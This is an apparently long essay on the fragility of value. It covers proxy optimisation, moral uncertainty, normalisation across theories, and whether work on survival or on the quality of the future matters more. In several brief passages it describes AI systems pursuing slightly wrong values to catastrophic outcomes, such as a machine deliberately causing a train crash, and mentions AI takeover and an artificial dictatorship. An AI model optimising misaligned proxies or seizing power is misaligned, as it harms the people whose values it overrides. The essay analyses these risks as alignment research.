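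We can bound B's loss if we measure the distance between A's and B's values by how differently they value each future, rather than by how similar their formulas look. If they never differ by more than ε on any feasible future, B loses at most 2ε, because relative to B, A can overrate its own favourite by at most ε and underrate B's by at most ε. In the first row, they never differ by more than 0.02, so B can lose at most 0.04, and in fact loses 0.02. In the fourth row, the formulas look similar but disagree as much as possible about the future A will choose, since a future of pure x is worth 1 to A and nothing to B.

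On a scale where the best future is worth 1, B can therefore lose more than half the value only if A and B disagree by more than 0.25 about some feasible future. One reader of Carlsmith's post concluded that these problems come from bad generalisation, so that values are safe if they are approximately right everywhere and dangerous if they are approximately right only in familiar cases.

Carlsmith quotes an illustration from the blogger Scott Alexander. Under most moral systems, we should give to charity and shouldn't steal from the poor. Taken to extremes, utilitarianism might imply that we should fill the universe with rats on heroin, while a religious morality might imply that we should sing praises forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. The verdicts of these systems were never close across all possible futures, but they seem close because in ordinary life we rarely face choices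 on which they differ.

### Proofs that nearly right values can fail

The fourth row of the table is an example of a general result that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). Suppose a machine always values having more of certain goods, but its values leave out other goods that people want. If its optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted good will be at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the machine could give up some of that good to get more of what it values. How much people lose depends on how low the omitted goods can go.

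A proxy could respond to every good and still be too simple, a point that *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) credits to Neth. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) discusses when maximising a proxy does harm, and suggests that this is a problem for applying decision theory in general.

They give the example of a machine that runs a restaurant. It values both the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction, but it may value meals so much more than its owners do that it serves as many as possible and leaves nobody satisfied. A machine that wants more of every good that people want will always end up at a point where no good can increase unless another decreases. Depending on how it trades these goods off against each other, it could end up at any such point, including the one people like least. This is weaker than Carlsmith's claim,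 because the machine's trade-offs might be wildly different from ours.

Another of their models comes closer to showing a slight difference in values. A machine controls two railway switches, which together have four possible settings. People value three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains crash, at 0. The machine assigns the same values to the first three but assigns 1 to the crash, so it causes the crash. With twenty switches there would be over a million settings, and the machine could still choose the worst one even if its values matched people's on all the others.

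The theorem implies that the worst result is certain only if the machine misjudges every setting that people consider perfect and at least one other. If a tenth of all settings are perfect, for example, it must misjudge more than a tenth of all settings. If it judges even one perfect setting correctly, it might choose that one. A view that counts many settings as perfect is therefore harder to ruin in this way than one that counts few. But even with fewer mistakes, the machine might rate a crash as highly as the perfect settings, and could then choose either.

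Cross and colleagues also prove a version for worlds that vary continuously. However small the permitted disagreement, some set of values stays within it on nearly all outcomes but peaks sharply at the outcome people consider worst, so an unlimited optimiser will choose that outcome.

These proofs show that disastrous values exist, but not how likely anyone is to have them. Cross and colleagues agree that a spike in exactly the wrong place isn't a natural mistake. They note that if we estimate the risk by assuming that simpler values are more likely, the answer can be as high or as low as we like, depending on the language used to measure simplicity. In *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, their less technical account, they add that requiring values to be close everywhere would rule out the worst cases, but they doubt that anyone could guarantee such closeness, since a single local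 mistake would violate it. The limit of 2ε is correct, but it may be of little practical help.

### Grace's doubts and the role of dynamics

One participant in the debate over Katja Grace's post proposed a way to test her expectation that learned values would go wrong less drastically than written ones. The test is to look at the picture that an image classifier scores as most like a cat. If it looks like a cat to us, the future that a machine scores highest by its learned values might look like a utopia to us. The participant then quoted research which found that this kind of optimisation tends to produce noise and strange patterns instead. Another participant replied that the classifiers had learned from too narrow a set of images, and that richer data would give them concepts closer to ours.

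Grace also argues that the case for fragility tends to assume that a machine gains power quickly and keeps its first values forever. If people can keep modifying the machine, the outcome depends on how strongly its errors push the future off course and how strongly people correct for them. For example, if errors add one unit of misdirection a year and people correct a tenth of the accumulated total each year, the total levels off at ten units.

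Grace thinks that even if correction eventually becomes impossible, we might recognise the result as a wondrous utopia, though not the best one imaginable. Even if that is true, the loss could be enormous, because on a linear view a wondrous future such as common-sense utopia falls far short of the best. But an argument that we will fall far short of the best doesn't support Yudkowsky's prediction that the future will be dull and pointless. Someone could agree with Grace that the future will probably be wonderful to live in and with Moorhouse and MacAskill that it will probably be far from the best.

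A later review of Grace's post argued that both sides had left out a step. The reviewer defined fragility as how much the final outcome's value changes when we alter the motives of whoever shapes the future, given some account of how events unfold (the "dynamics"). The same faulty values could be disastrous in a single powerful maximiser but fairly harmless in a cautious one, or in a society that notices and corrects problems. We therefore can't say whether value is fragile until we specify both the changes in motives and the dynamics.

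The reviewer also defended Yudkowsky's original claim, which doesn't assume that anyone will build a maximising machine. It assumes only that the future won't be good unless something pushes it that way, because resources have many other uses and most of these do little good by human standards. This seems right, but it leaves open how precise the push has to be.

A commenter on the review suggested modelling sensitivity by the curvature of the utility function, as in the earlier example where v = 1 − x² − 10,000y². On this proposal, B loses little if the future can vary only along x, the flat direction. B's value is fragile if the future can also vary along y and A's values differ from B's in a way that moves A's favourite outcome along y.

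However, steepness can also protect B if A shares it. Suppose A's value is B's value plus a small mistake, 0.01x + 0.01y. The mistake moves A's favourite outcome by 0.005 along x but by only 0.0000005 along y, because A also thinks departures along y are terrible. B loses ten thousand times less from the movement along y than from the movement along x. But if A's values lack the term −10,000y², A will push y as far as it can, and B loses the entire value of the best future once y reaches 0.01. As with the two goods, B is fairly safe when A shares its strongest concerns but weighs them a little differently, and is in the most danger when A lacks one of them.

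### Mild optimisation and many optimisers

Carlsmith's claim is about very intense optimisation, so it doesn't apply to someone who wants at least one paperclip and stops after making it. He also thinks paperclips are a misleading example, because wanting only paperclips is far more than a slight departure from human values. Even weak optimisation for paperclips would produce little that people want. If a machine were instead trying to be helpful, harmless and honest but had a slightly odd idea of each, it is much less clear how hard it would have to optimise before it did great damage.

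Cross and colleagues recommend designs that limit optimisation, such as quantilizers, which choose at random from their highest-ranked options instead of always taking the top one. In the railway with twenty switches, a machine that chose at random from its top 1 per cent of settings would cause the crash only about once in ten thousand choices.

Mild optimisation loses much of the achievable value if the distribution of value has a fat tail. Suppose a civilisation has exactly the right values and picks at random from the best 1 per cent of ways to use its resources. If value is lognormally distributed with σ = 3, it gets on average about a tenth of the value of the 99.99th-percentile use. If σ = 0.1, it gets about 90 per cent. Mild optimisation can therefore protect people with easygoing views against slightly wrong values at little loss, but people with fussy views may have to give up most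 of what they hoped for to get the same protection.

B's position also depends on whether A alone is in control. Carlsmith reports that people tend to worry less about fragility when many agents share power, even if none of them has exactly the right values, but he hasn't found a strong reason for worrying less. If one agent fills its share of the universe with paperclips, another with staples and a third with thumbtacks, someone who values none of these is no better off than if a single agent had filled the whole universe with paperclips.

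The example of the two goods suggests one reason. Suppose a hundred agents have equal shares of the resources, ninety-nine of them want only x, and one wants only y. Together they produce 99 per cent x and 1 per cent y. If B measures value as x^0.99 × y^0.01, this is exactly the mix B would have chosen, although none of the hundred agents shares B's values. A single agent who wanted only x would have produced no y, so the outcome would have had no value for B.

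This works only if B cares about the total amounts of x and y across the whole future. Suppose x is happiness, y is freedom, and B thinks a life needs both to be worth anything. If ninety-nine agents fill their territories with happy people who have no freedom, and the hundredth fills its territory with free people who are never happy, the future is still worth nothing to B.

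## Weighing fragile and robust theories under moral uncertainty

A planner who worries about having slightly wrong values is probably also unsure which values are right. They might lean towards a linear view but also take seriously the easygoing view that a happy solar system is nearly as good as anything could be. The right choice then depends on how much influence each view has on the decision.

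MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend a default rule. Under this rule, an agent multiplies the value that each theory gives an option by the probability that the theory is true, adds up the results, and chooses the option with the highest total. Someone who is fairly sure that chickens have no rights might still avoid eating them, because the meal matters little and the killing would matter a lot if chickens did have rights.

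### The missing unit

The rule works only if values from different theories come in the same unit. If a theory's ranking of gambles satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, the ranking fixes the relative sizes of the theory's differences in value. But multiplying all the theory's values by a thousand leaves the ranking unchanged. We therefore can't use such rankings to determine whether the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is larger on a linear view than on a bounded one.

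Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) point out in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that economists have long faced the same puzzle in comparing people. Even if we knew exactly which gambles over coffee and tea Alice would accept, and which gambles over beer and vodka Bob would accept, we couldn't tell whether Alice cares more about getting coffee than Bob does about getting beer. Normalisation means choosing units that put different people, or different theories, on a common scale.

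MacAskill and colleagues think we can sometimes compare values across theories, although some philosophers conclude that we never can. For example, two forms of utilitarianism might agree about humans, but only one counts animals, each as half a human. A world with 100 humans and 800 animals is worth 100 if animals don't count and 500 if they do. It seems obvious that a human life has the same value on both theories. If we instead made this world worth 100 on both, 100 humans without any animals would be worth only 20 on the theory that counts animals, so starting to care about animals would mean caring less about humans.

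The philosopher Brian Hedden imagines a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halve average happiness. Suppose average happiness starts at 1, and we make the obvious comparison by counting a unit of average happiness the same as a unit of total happiness. The policy is then 6 billion units better according to total utilitarianism, but half a unit worse according to average utilitarianism. The rule of maximising expected moral value therefore recommends the policy unless the average view is at least 12 billion times as likely to be true. Philosophers call this swamping. Greaves and Ord argue in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* that it is systematic. As more lives are at stake, the rule pushes us towards the options that rank best on total and critical-level views, even if we think those views unlikely.

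### Three views with equal credence

Moorhouse and MacAskill apply the rule to three utilitarian views, giving each a probability of one third. The first view has no limits on value, the second has an upper limit but no lower limit, and the third has both. On every view, extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1.

| Outcome | Unbounded | Upper and lower limits | Upper limit only |
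|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

Common-sense utopia has an average value of (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3, or about 0.533, so it is as good as a gamble with a 53 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 47 per cent chance of extinction. (The essay gives 54 per cent, although its sum comes to 0.533.) So someone who gives a third of their credence to a very fussy view can still count common-sense utopia as mostly great.

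The planner then chooses between two options. The safety-focused option has a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia, a 5 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. The upside-focused option has a 70 per cent chance of the best feasible future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of a dystopia, which we assume is the worst feasible future.

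| Option | Unbounded | Upper and lower limits | Upper limit only | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Upside-focused | 0.60 | 0.60 | −999.3 | −333 |

The last view, which has only an upper limit, determines the result almost by itself. Without it, the averages would be 0.41 and 0.60, and the upside-focused option would be better. If we split the remaining probability evenly between the other two views, a probability of about one in 5,300 for this view is enough to reverse that ranking. This view is easygoing about good futures, so a theory can be robust in one direction and still swamp the others because it gives so much weight to bad outcomes.

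### Choosing what the views agree about

If we set extinction to 0 and the best feasible future to 1 on every view, we assume that all three views agree on how much better that future is than extinction. We could instead assume that they agree about something else. The next table compares the same two options under several such assumptions, with extinction always at 0. The units differ between rows, so values can only be compared within a row.

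| What we treat as equal across the views | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|
| The gap between extinction and the best future | 0.53 | −333 |
| The gap between extinction and the worst future | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| The gap between the worst and best futures | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Variance, with all four outcomes equally likely | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Variance, with the best future at 10%, the worst at 0.1%, and the other two equally likely | 0.66 | 0.08 |
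| Pairwise judgements about what the views share | 167 | 1,667 |

Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the methods in the top three rows because they depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect is over a billion times larger than they had thought. On an unbounded view, the best feasible future was therefore over a billion times better than previously thought. If we always set the value of that future to 1, the value of any benefit of known size has to shrink by the same factor. It seems absurd that news about distant galaxies should have made someone deciding whether to help a million people give the unbounded view less than a billionth of its earlier weight.

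Variance normalisation instead chooses units so that every view's values have the same variance, a standard measure of spread, under a fixed set of prior probabilities. Because the priors are fixed, new evidence about the universe doesn't change the units. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this approach more plausible. Under their numerical assumptions, both options are about equally attractive, with the safety-focused one slightly ahead.

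The two variance rows show that the result depends heavily on the priors. If the worst future is very unlikely, values on the view with only an upper limit usually vary little, so equalising the variances stretches that view's scale. A 10 per cent chance of the worst future then counts for far more than it does when all four outcomes are equally likely. Two people with the same moral credences could therefore disagree about which option is better because their priors about the future differ.

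Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively prefer variance to other statistical measures because they want theories with equal credence to have equal influence. Matching theories' worst and best outcomes gives too much influence to theories that sort everything into two classes. In their example, Sophie could lie to a murderer to save her family. She is 99 per cent sure of a utilitarian view whose best and worst outcomes are ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony, and 1 per cent sure of a view on which lying is absolutely wrong. If both views have the same range, lying is as bad on the absolute view as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one. Sophie then shouldn't lie, even if she gives the absolute view only a one in a hundred million chance of being right.

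A view on which the value of a peaceful future jumps from 0.1 to 1 once a trillion people have lived also divides most futures into two classes. Matching the extremes would therefore give this view too much influence over any choice that might affect whether the population reaches a trillion.

The aim of giving theories equal influence is disputable. We owe fairness to people, not to theories, and if a theory implies that little is at stake, perhaps it should have little influence. The paper's three authors disagree about whether equal influence has any bearing on how theories really compare. Equalising variance also works badly for some fragile views. A power law with α at or below 2 has no finite variance to equalise. Setting a maximum value would fix this, but the unit would then depend on the maximum. For α = 1, raising the maximum a billionfold makes the standard deviation about 32,000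 times larger.

The pairwise method relies on something that two views have in common. The unbounded view and the view with only an upper limit both count bad things in proportion to their amount, so they plausibly agree on how bad the worst future is. The two bounded views plausibly agree on how good it is to go from extinction to their shared upper limit. If we leave the bounded views as they are, the worst future must therefore be worth −10,000 on the unbounded view. This makes the best future worth 10,000 on that view and common-sense utopia worth 1. The upside-focused option is then far better on average, and it remains better as long as the unbounded view has a probability above about 8 per cent, with the remaining probability split evenly between the two bounded views.

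### Why fussy views tend to win

On both approaches that Moorhouse and MacAskill find most plausible, the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is larger if value is unbounded. When every option is better than extinction, unbounded views, which are fussy, should therefore account for most of the difference between the options. But Moorhouse and MacAskill call such comparisons "very thorny" and don't want to push any strong conclusions, partly because plausible methods give different answers about which option is best.

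The figure of 0.0001 for common-sense utopia understates how much unbounded views dominate. Suppose the choice is between common-sense utopia for certain and a gamble with a 1 per cent chance of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. On the pairwise scale, the gamble is better if the unbounded view has a probability above 0.8 per cent. But on a linear view, common-sense utopia may be worth only about 10^(−22) of the best feasible future, in which case a probability of about 10^(−20) for the linear view is enough to make the gamble better.

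In a footnote, Moorhouse and MacAskill mention a way to resist this. On an unbounded view, influence matters most in worlds where people could create far more value than they can in ours. If we were allocating influence before knowing anything about the world, perhaps we should concentrate that view's influence in those worlds, which would leave it very little in this one. Variance normalisation can have the same effect. If the priors include a one-in-a-million chance of a universe that could hold a billion times as much value as ours, the standard deviation on a linear view is about a million times the value of our best feasible future. After normalisation, everything we could achieve would have very little value on that view.

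This argument may prove too much, because it would also leave a linear view with almost no influence over ordinary choices. A person who was 99 per cent sure of total utilitarianism would then mostly follow the theory they gave the other 1 per cent.

### Lexical views in an average

Lexical views can completely outweigh other theories in an average. MacAskill and colleagues describe Doug, who could save ten people by lying. He is almost certain that utilitarianism is true but gives a little credence to a view on which lying is wrong whatever the consequences. If lying is infinitely wrong on that view, then Doug should not lie under the rule, however small his credence in the view.

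Jacob Ross, who first raised the problem, suggests either accepting the result or giving views like this no more than an infinitely small probability. MacAskill and colleagues think such a low probability is overconfident, since serious philosophers have apparently held these views. Accepting the result doesn't work either, because Doug should also give some credence to a view on which letting the ten people die is infinitely wrong. Both of his options then have a chance of being infinitely bad, so the rule can't rank them.

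We can avoid undefined results by giving each option two scores and using the lower-ranking score only to break ties. But we then have to decide which score should include the other theories' values. The threshold ordering, which counts welfare below 50 only as a tie-breaker, ranks raising one person from 49.9 to 50 as an improvement even if a million others fall from 49.9 to 1. Suppose this ordering has a probability of 1 per cent and a total view has 99 per cent. If the total view's values go in the tie-breaking score, the change is still an improvement. If they go in the higher-ranking score, the loss of nearly 49 million points of welfare easily outweighs the threshold ordering's gain of 50.

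MacAskill and colleagues suggest dividing one's credence between the two placements. This protects both Doug and the million people, since even a one-in-fifty-million credence in a total view whose values go in the higher-ranking score rules out the change. But a tiny credence still decides the matter, because that version of the total view now swamps everything else, including the lexical view.

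Another suggestion is to treat lexical views as mere rankings, with no information about how much better one option is than another. The Borda rule then scores each option by how many alternatives it beats on each theory, weighted by credence in that theory. With two options, if a lexical view has a probability of 1 per cent and a total view has 99 per cent, the option that the total view ranks higher wins. But this ignores how much is at stake on the lexical view, which seems wrong if its defenders believe, as many do, that torture is vastly worse than a headache and not just lower in a ranking.

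Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, raises a different problem for the Borda rule, variance normalisation and following whichever theory seems most likely. Each sometimes recommends a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series on every theory the person believes possible. Makins, in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, proposes asking how much you would want an option if a given theory were true, rather than how much value the theory assigns to it. A person's desires might well level off where a theory's values don't, which would limit swamping. But someone who wholeheartedly accepted a linear view might want a full universe 10^22 times as much as a single full star system, in which case their desires wouldn't level off.

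Côté (2023), in *There is no such thing as expected moral choice-worthiness*, argues that on very minimal assumptions about what counts as a moral theory, the expected value the rule needs is undefined, and that any way of handling moral uncertainty will produce pathological results. If Côté is right, no choice of units will fully satisfy the planner.

### Giving robust theories a small share

The planner may not always have to weigh the theories against each other. *Notes on the possibility of moral progress* (2026), a post by Michael Dickens on Philosophical Multicore, suggests giving a tiny part of the universe to theories that can be satisfied and the rest to theories on which more is always better. If one theory values humanity's survival but not the number of humans, and another favors filling the universe with the beings that have the most welfare, leaving humans a small region would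 almost fully satisfy both.

On the bounded view where x common-sense utopias are worth 1 − 2^(−x), ten star systems out of 10^22 are enough for a value above 0.999. Giving up those ten systems reduces the value on a linear view by only one part in 10^21. The star systems don't need to be divided among the three utilitarian views in the table, because those views agree about what is good and differ only about how much it matters to have more of it.

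But giving up a small share of the universe isn't always a small sacrifice on a common scale. Suppose that a linear and a bounded view assign the same value to the first common-sense utopia, as they roughly do under the pairwise method, and that the best use of a star system on the linear view is a thousand times as good as that utopia. Using one star system as the bounded view recommends then raises the probability-weighted average value only if the bounded view is about a thousand times as likely to be true as the linear view. A planner who accepts the pairwise scale and maximises this average would usually give the bounded view nothing. The case for sharing depends on wanting each theory to influence the outcome, or on measuring the loss under each theory as a fraction of the value that was possible under it.

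Even if a view puts an upper limit on value, achieving most of the possible value can still require most of the universe. The Saturation View is bounded, but MacAskill prefers a version on which near-copies keep adding almost their full value until there are perhaps 10^36 of them. If there were a hundred billion people around each of 10^22 stars, one generation would live through about 2.5 × 10^42 seconds of experience. Spread evenly over 10^24 distinct patches of the landscape, this would put only about 2.5 × 10^18 seconds in each. Further resources would still add almost as much value as the first, so a small region couldn't provide close to the value achievable with the whole universe.

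Dickens sees two limits to his proposal. First, someone who thinks we have no duty to do more good may still think it would be better if we did, and would then want the rest of the universe used well by their standards. Second, if two theories value incompatible things, and on each theory more is always better, we have to choose between them. If each theory values only one use of resources, the future can be mostly great on at most one of them, because the two uses can't each take up more than half the universe. Dickens hopes that discoveries will settle many such disputes. For example, if two identical minds turned out to have no more experience between them than one, even a hedonist would have no reason to make copies.

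Giving people their own territory is no use if they object to what happens everywhere else. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention environmentalist and suffering-focused views on which settling other stars is a catastrophe, however people divide the stars. An environmentalist who values each untouched star equally could at least accept a compromise, though leaving half the stars untouched would be only half as good as leaving them all untouched. But someone who thinks any large-scale settlement ruins the future would gain nothing from even a billion-star reserve if large-scale settlement went ahead elsewhere.

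Views that give overriding weight to extreme suffering require a rule against it that holds everywhere, rather than control of a region. Such a rule might sacrifice little of what other views value. If the best use of resources on a linear view involves no suffering, banning torture sacrifices nothing on that view, and if enforcement takes 1 per cent of all resources, the future loses only 1 per cent of its value. But with a hundred billion people around each of 10^22 stars, a safeguard that fails for one person in a trillion trillion would still leave a billion people to be tortured. On a view where one hour of torture outweighs any amount of good, that future is worse than extinction.

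## What fragility implies for shaping the future

A planner who has decided how much weight to give each moral view still has to choose what to work on. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) distinguishes between making near-term survival more likely and making the future better if we survive. In a forum post introducing the same series, *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), he argues that more is at stake in the quality of the future than in whether we survive. Failing to survive, in his sense, includes any near-term event that locks in a future with almost no value. A takeover by AI systems with worthless goals would count even if it left some humans alive.

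If extinction has a value of 0 and the best feasible future has a value of 1, the expected value of the future is s × f, where s is the chance of survival and f is the expected value of the future if we survive. In MacAskill's example, s is 0.8 and f is 0.1, so the expected value is 0.08. Removing every risk to survival would add 0.02. Making every future in which we survive as good as the best feasible one would add 0.72, which is 36 times as much.

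In general, survival work could add at most (1 − s)f and work on quality at most s(1 − f), so work on quality could add more whenever s is greater than f. MacAskill believes that f is at most 0.1. In a reply on the LessWrong copy of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, he points out that the argument then only requires a catastrophic risk below 90 per cent, not below 10 per cent as one commenter had thought. He admits that the argument gets weaker as the risk rises.

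Nobody can solve either problem completely, so the ratio of 36 is a poor guide to where a year's work does the most good. In the same example, one more percentage point of f adds 0.008 to expected value and one more point of s adds 0.001, a ratio of only 8. Because expected value is the product of s and f, a 1 per cent relative increase in either adds the same amount. A low f therefore favours work on quality only if adding a point to f isn't correspondingly harder than adding a point to s.

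To add that point, we have to know which details matter, be able to change them, and make the change last. Suppose a project would raise f from 0.10 to 0.11 if all three conditions held, and each has an independent 50 per cent chance of holding. Its expected gain is 0.001, the same as from one extra point of survival. Fragility makes the first condition harder to meet, because if tiny details matter enormously, we can easily pick the wrong one, and the project might then lower f. MacAskill accepts that if his argument fails, it will be because nobody can do this work. He replies that preventing AI disasters and pandemics also looked hopeless a decade ago, before people tried.

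Surviving this century achieves little if the dangers continue. MacAskill replies that a later extinction would cut short the benefits of both work on survival and work on improving the future, so this possibility doesn't affect the comparison between them.

He also thinks survival will get attention anyway because people badly want to stay alive. By his account, Americans would together pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 per cent chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone, while few people worry about subtle moral mistakes thousands of years from now. But people don't always act on strong desires. Commenters pointed out that people spend more on their local sports teams than on research into ageing, and that a company may risk everyone's lives because it expects its rivals to do the same. Work on the quality of the far future is probably still more neglected, but survival may be more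 neglected than the trillion-dollar figure suggests.

### Why a narrow target needn't mean a miss

A narrow target doesn't by itself make f low, because people may aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill's sequel to their essay on eutopia, points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, given survival, at under 1 per cent of the best feasible value. Arguments like this raised his estimate to nearly 10 per cent, and further analysis lowered it slightly, to between 5 and 10 per cent.

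People could create a mostly-great future if most of those with power worked out what makes a future good and wanted to bring it about. They would have to want whatever is actually best, not just what they currently believe is best. For example, someone who helps the poor from this motive would switch to another cause if they learned it was better. If reflection reliably gave people this knowledge and motive, even a dictator might create a mostly-great future.

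Forethought doubts that it would. People with very different values now agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but these are useful for almost any purpose. A hedonist and someone who cares about satisfying preferences both want to cure diseases. Once everyone is healthy and rich, the hedonist may want to create uniform bliss in which people hardly have preferences any more. Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who each walk ten metres from the same spot are still close together, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart.

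Past moral progress isn't strong evidence either. We judge history by values we inherited from it, so it would look like progress whatever values it had produced. Some of the progress also happened because the victims of injustice could protest and organise. Chickens and people who will never exist can't do this. Developers could also design digital minds that never complain.

A more hopeful argument is that as people spend more on themselves, they gain less from each extra dollar, so very rich people will spend most of their money on doing good. Suppose someone's satisfaction is ln(c) + g/10,000,000, where c is the number of dollars they spend on themselves and g the number they spend on doing good. They will spend the first $10 million on themselves and everything else on doing good, so with $10 billion they will give away 99.9 per cent. Real billionaires give away much less. Forethought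 puts their total wealth at about $16 trillion, which at a 5 per cent return yields $800 billion a year, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income. Some selfish desires may also never level off, such as the desire for more copies of oneself or for a larger monument than a rival's.

Forethought's main argument against convergence is a dilemma about the nature of morality. If there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, careful reasoners may find them, but the facts may be so alien that people don't want to act on them or would rather not learn them. If there are no such facts, then what is good depends on what each person would value after reflecting in the way they prefer, and different people have little reason to converge. Even two classical utilitarians would converge only if they agreed about which experiences are best and which physical structures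 produce them most efficiently.

The first half of the dilemma shows only that convergence might fail. The second half is stronger, but it depends on each person's target still being narrow after reflection. If those targets weren't narrow, people could disagree about many things and still give one another mostly-great futures.

A good future might not require anyone to aim at the good. People who care only about their own happiness might fill the future with happiness, just as sailors who care only about their wages can bring a ship to the right island. But they would have no reason to create more happy people who were of no use to them. The best experiences might also be possible only for minds so unlike ours that nobody could become one and remain the same person.

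### Trade between value systems

Forethought thinks trade is a more likely route to a mostly-great future. Trade might work even if only a small minority, perhaps one person in a million, comes to hold the right view and wants to act on it. A collector with a tiny share of the world's wealth might still buy most of the known Roman coins with a portrait of Julius Caesar, because their owners would rather have the money. Similarly, people content with common-sense utopia might take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to total utilitarians, and both groups would get almost everything they wanted.

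Groups can also gain by using the same resources to serve both their values. If one group values bliss and another values wisdom, they could create beings who have both. Suppose such beings give each group 90 per cent of the value it would get from having the same resources to itself. If all resources went to such beings, each group would get 90 per cent of the value of its best feasible future, compared with 50 per cent if they divided the universe equally.

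People with different linear views usually have less to offer each other, because each wants to use every galaxy for their own very specific purpose. Trade can be hardest between people with similar views. For example, two people who want to fill the universe with worship of different gods have no obvious compromise, though either could trade with an environmentalist. If the right view is linear, how well it does therefore depends mostly on the share of resources its supporters hold before any trade. Forethought guesses that altruistic preferences are about ten times as common among people with roughly linear preferences as in the whole population. So if one person in a thousand is an altruist, about one in a hundred people with roughly linear preferences is. If the people with these preferences divide the universe equally, the altruists all have exactly the right values, and everyone else's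 share is worth almost nothing, the future would be worth only about a hundredth of the best feasible one.

Bargaining also creates an opportunity for threats. Someone who wants more galaxies could threaten to torture animals unless people who care about animals hand over their galaxies. If a unit of resources can do a hundred times as much harm as good, using half a per cent of all resources to carry out such threats lowers the value of an otherwise perfect future from 1 to 0.495. Even if nobody carries out a threat, people with the right values may lose most of their resources to extortion.

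Forethought's verdicts on whether trade would lead to a mostly-great future depend on the correct moral view:

| Correct view | If people carry out some threats | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit, goods and bads aggregated jointly, bads not weighted heavily | Likely | Likely |
| Upper limit, goods and bads aggregated jointly, bads weighted heavily | Unlikely | Likely |
| Upper limit, goods and bads aggregated separately | Unlikely | Likely |
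| No upper limit, bads not weighted heavily | Uncertain, and unlikely unless the view combines well with others | Unlikely unless the view combines well with others |
| No upper limit, bads weighted heavily | Unlikely | Unlikely |

The right-hand column's assessment of separate aggregation seems too optimistic. On the version with a low limit, harm in one part in 10^22 of a full universe is enough to halve the universe's value. That harm could come from a threat, an accident or ordinary cruelty, so preventing threats would help but wouldn't be enough.

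Trade can fail in less dramatic ways too. If only a few people hold power, there may be nobody to bargain for the right view. A majority might ban something it slightly dislikes, even though a minority values it above everything else. Trade may also fail if it comes too late. People who are still fairly poor may give up distant galaxies in return for a comfortable life, but once they have that, all their remaining wants may be for galaxies.

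### Value that nobody wants

Even ideal trade can't produce something that nobody asks for. The forum post behind the Moral Power Laws hypothesis raises the concern that what matters most may be very strange and that almost nobody will care about it. In its example, animals might account for 99.9999 per cent of the value in the world today. Human concern for humans would then still cover a millionth of what matters. According to the post, the overlap between what people care about and what matters is likely to shrink as technology lets people create whatever they like, because they will have many more ways to miss the best options.

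According to the post, this might happen whether or not there are moral facts. If there are, people won't necessarily discover them. On some accounts, moral facts have no causal influence, so nothing draws people towards them. On others, we detect them through empathy or by reasoning in a particular way, and our successors may lack the empathy or reason differently. If there are no moral facts, one might object that something nobody cares about has no value to lose, but something may still matter enormously to one person on reflection and not at all to anyone else.

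A reader of the post added that convergence might happen, but too slowly. If people make irreversible decisions about space within decades, it won't help that they would have agreed after a million years.

The post suggests that the value of the future is at least the chance of ideal trade multiplied by the share of resources held by people who value the right things. With a 10 per cent chance of ideal trade and a share of one in a million, this lower bound is one ten-millionth. Persuading even a few people to care about a neglected source of value could therefore raise the bound many times over. But someone has to identify that source first, and the more alien it is, the less reason we have to trust anyone who claims to have found it.

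### Whether to work on the fragile cases

A low f leaves much room for improvement, but it may also be a sign that improvement is hard. Shulman makes this point in a comment on MacAskill and finm's summary of the essay on eutopia. If value is the product of many factors and people usually get most of them wrong, fixing a few will still leave most of them wrong. It may be easy to make such a future ten times better, but this might only raise its value from 10^(−10) to 10^(−9) of the best future's value.

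He thinks that far more is at stake in worlds where people systematically get things right, perhaps because they reason better, bargain better and are wealthier. In those worlds, the most useful work is to prevent disruptions to an otherwise excellent outcome. His example is a permanent dictatorship, human or artificial, that does whimsical and terrible things.

Suppose we think the two kinds of world are equally likely. Making the fragile world ten times better adds 0.5 × 9 × 10^(−10), or 4.5 × 10^(−10), to the expected value of the future. In the other world, a one-in-a-billion reduction in the chance of a disruption that would destroy everything adds 5 × 10^(−10), which is slightly more.

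A reply to Shulman accepted his argument for a hundred factors but not for five. In the model where independent factors average 0.5, perfecting one factor always doubles the expected value. With five factors, the expected value rises from 0.03 to 0.06, a worthwhile gain. With a hundred, it rises from about 8 × 10^(−31) to 1.6 × 10^(−30). A critic of the series had concluded that if there are hundreds of factors, improving the future must be astronomically more important than surviving. That is right as a ratio, but only because survival is worth almost nothing in such a world. Any improvement we could realistically make would be worth almost nothing too.

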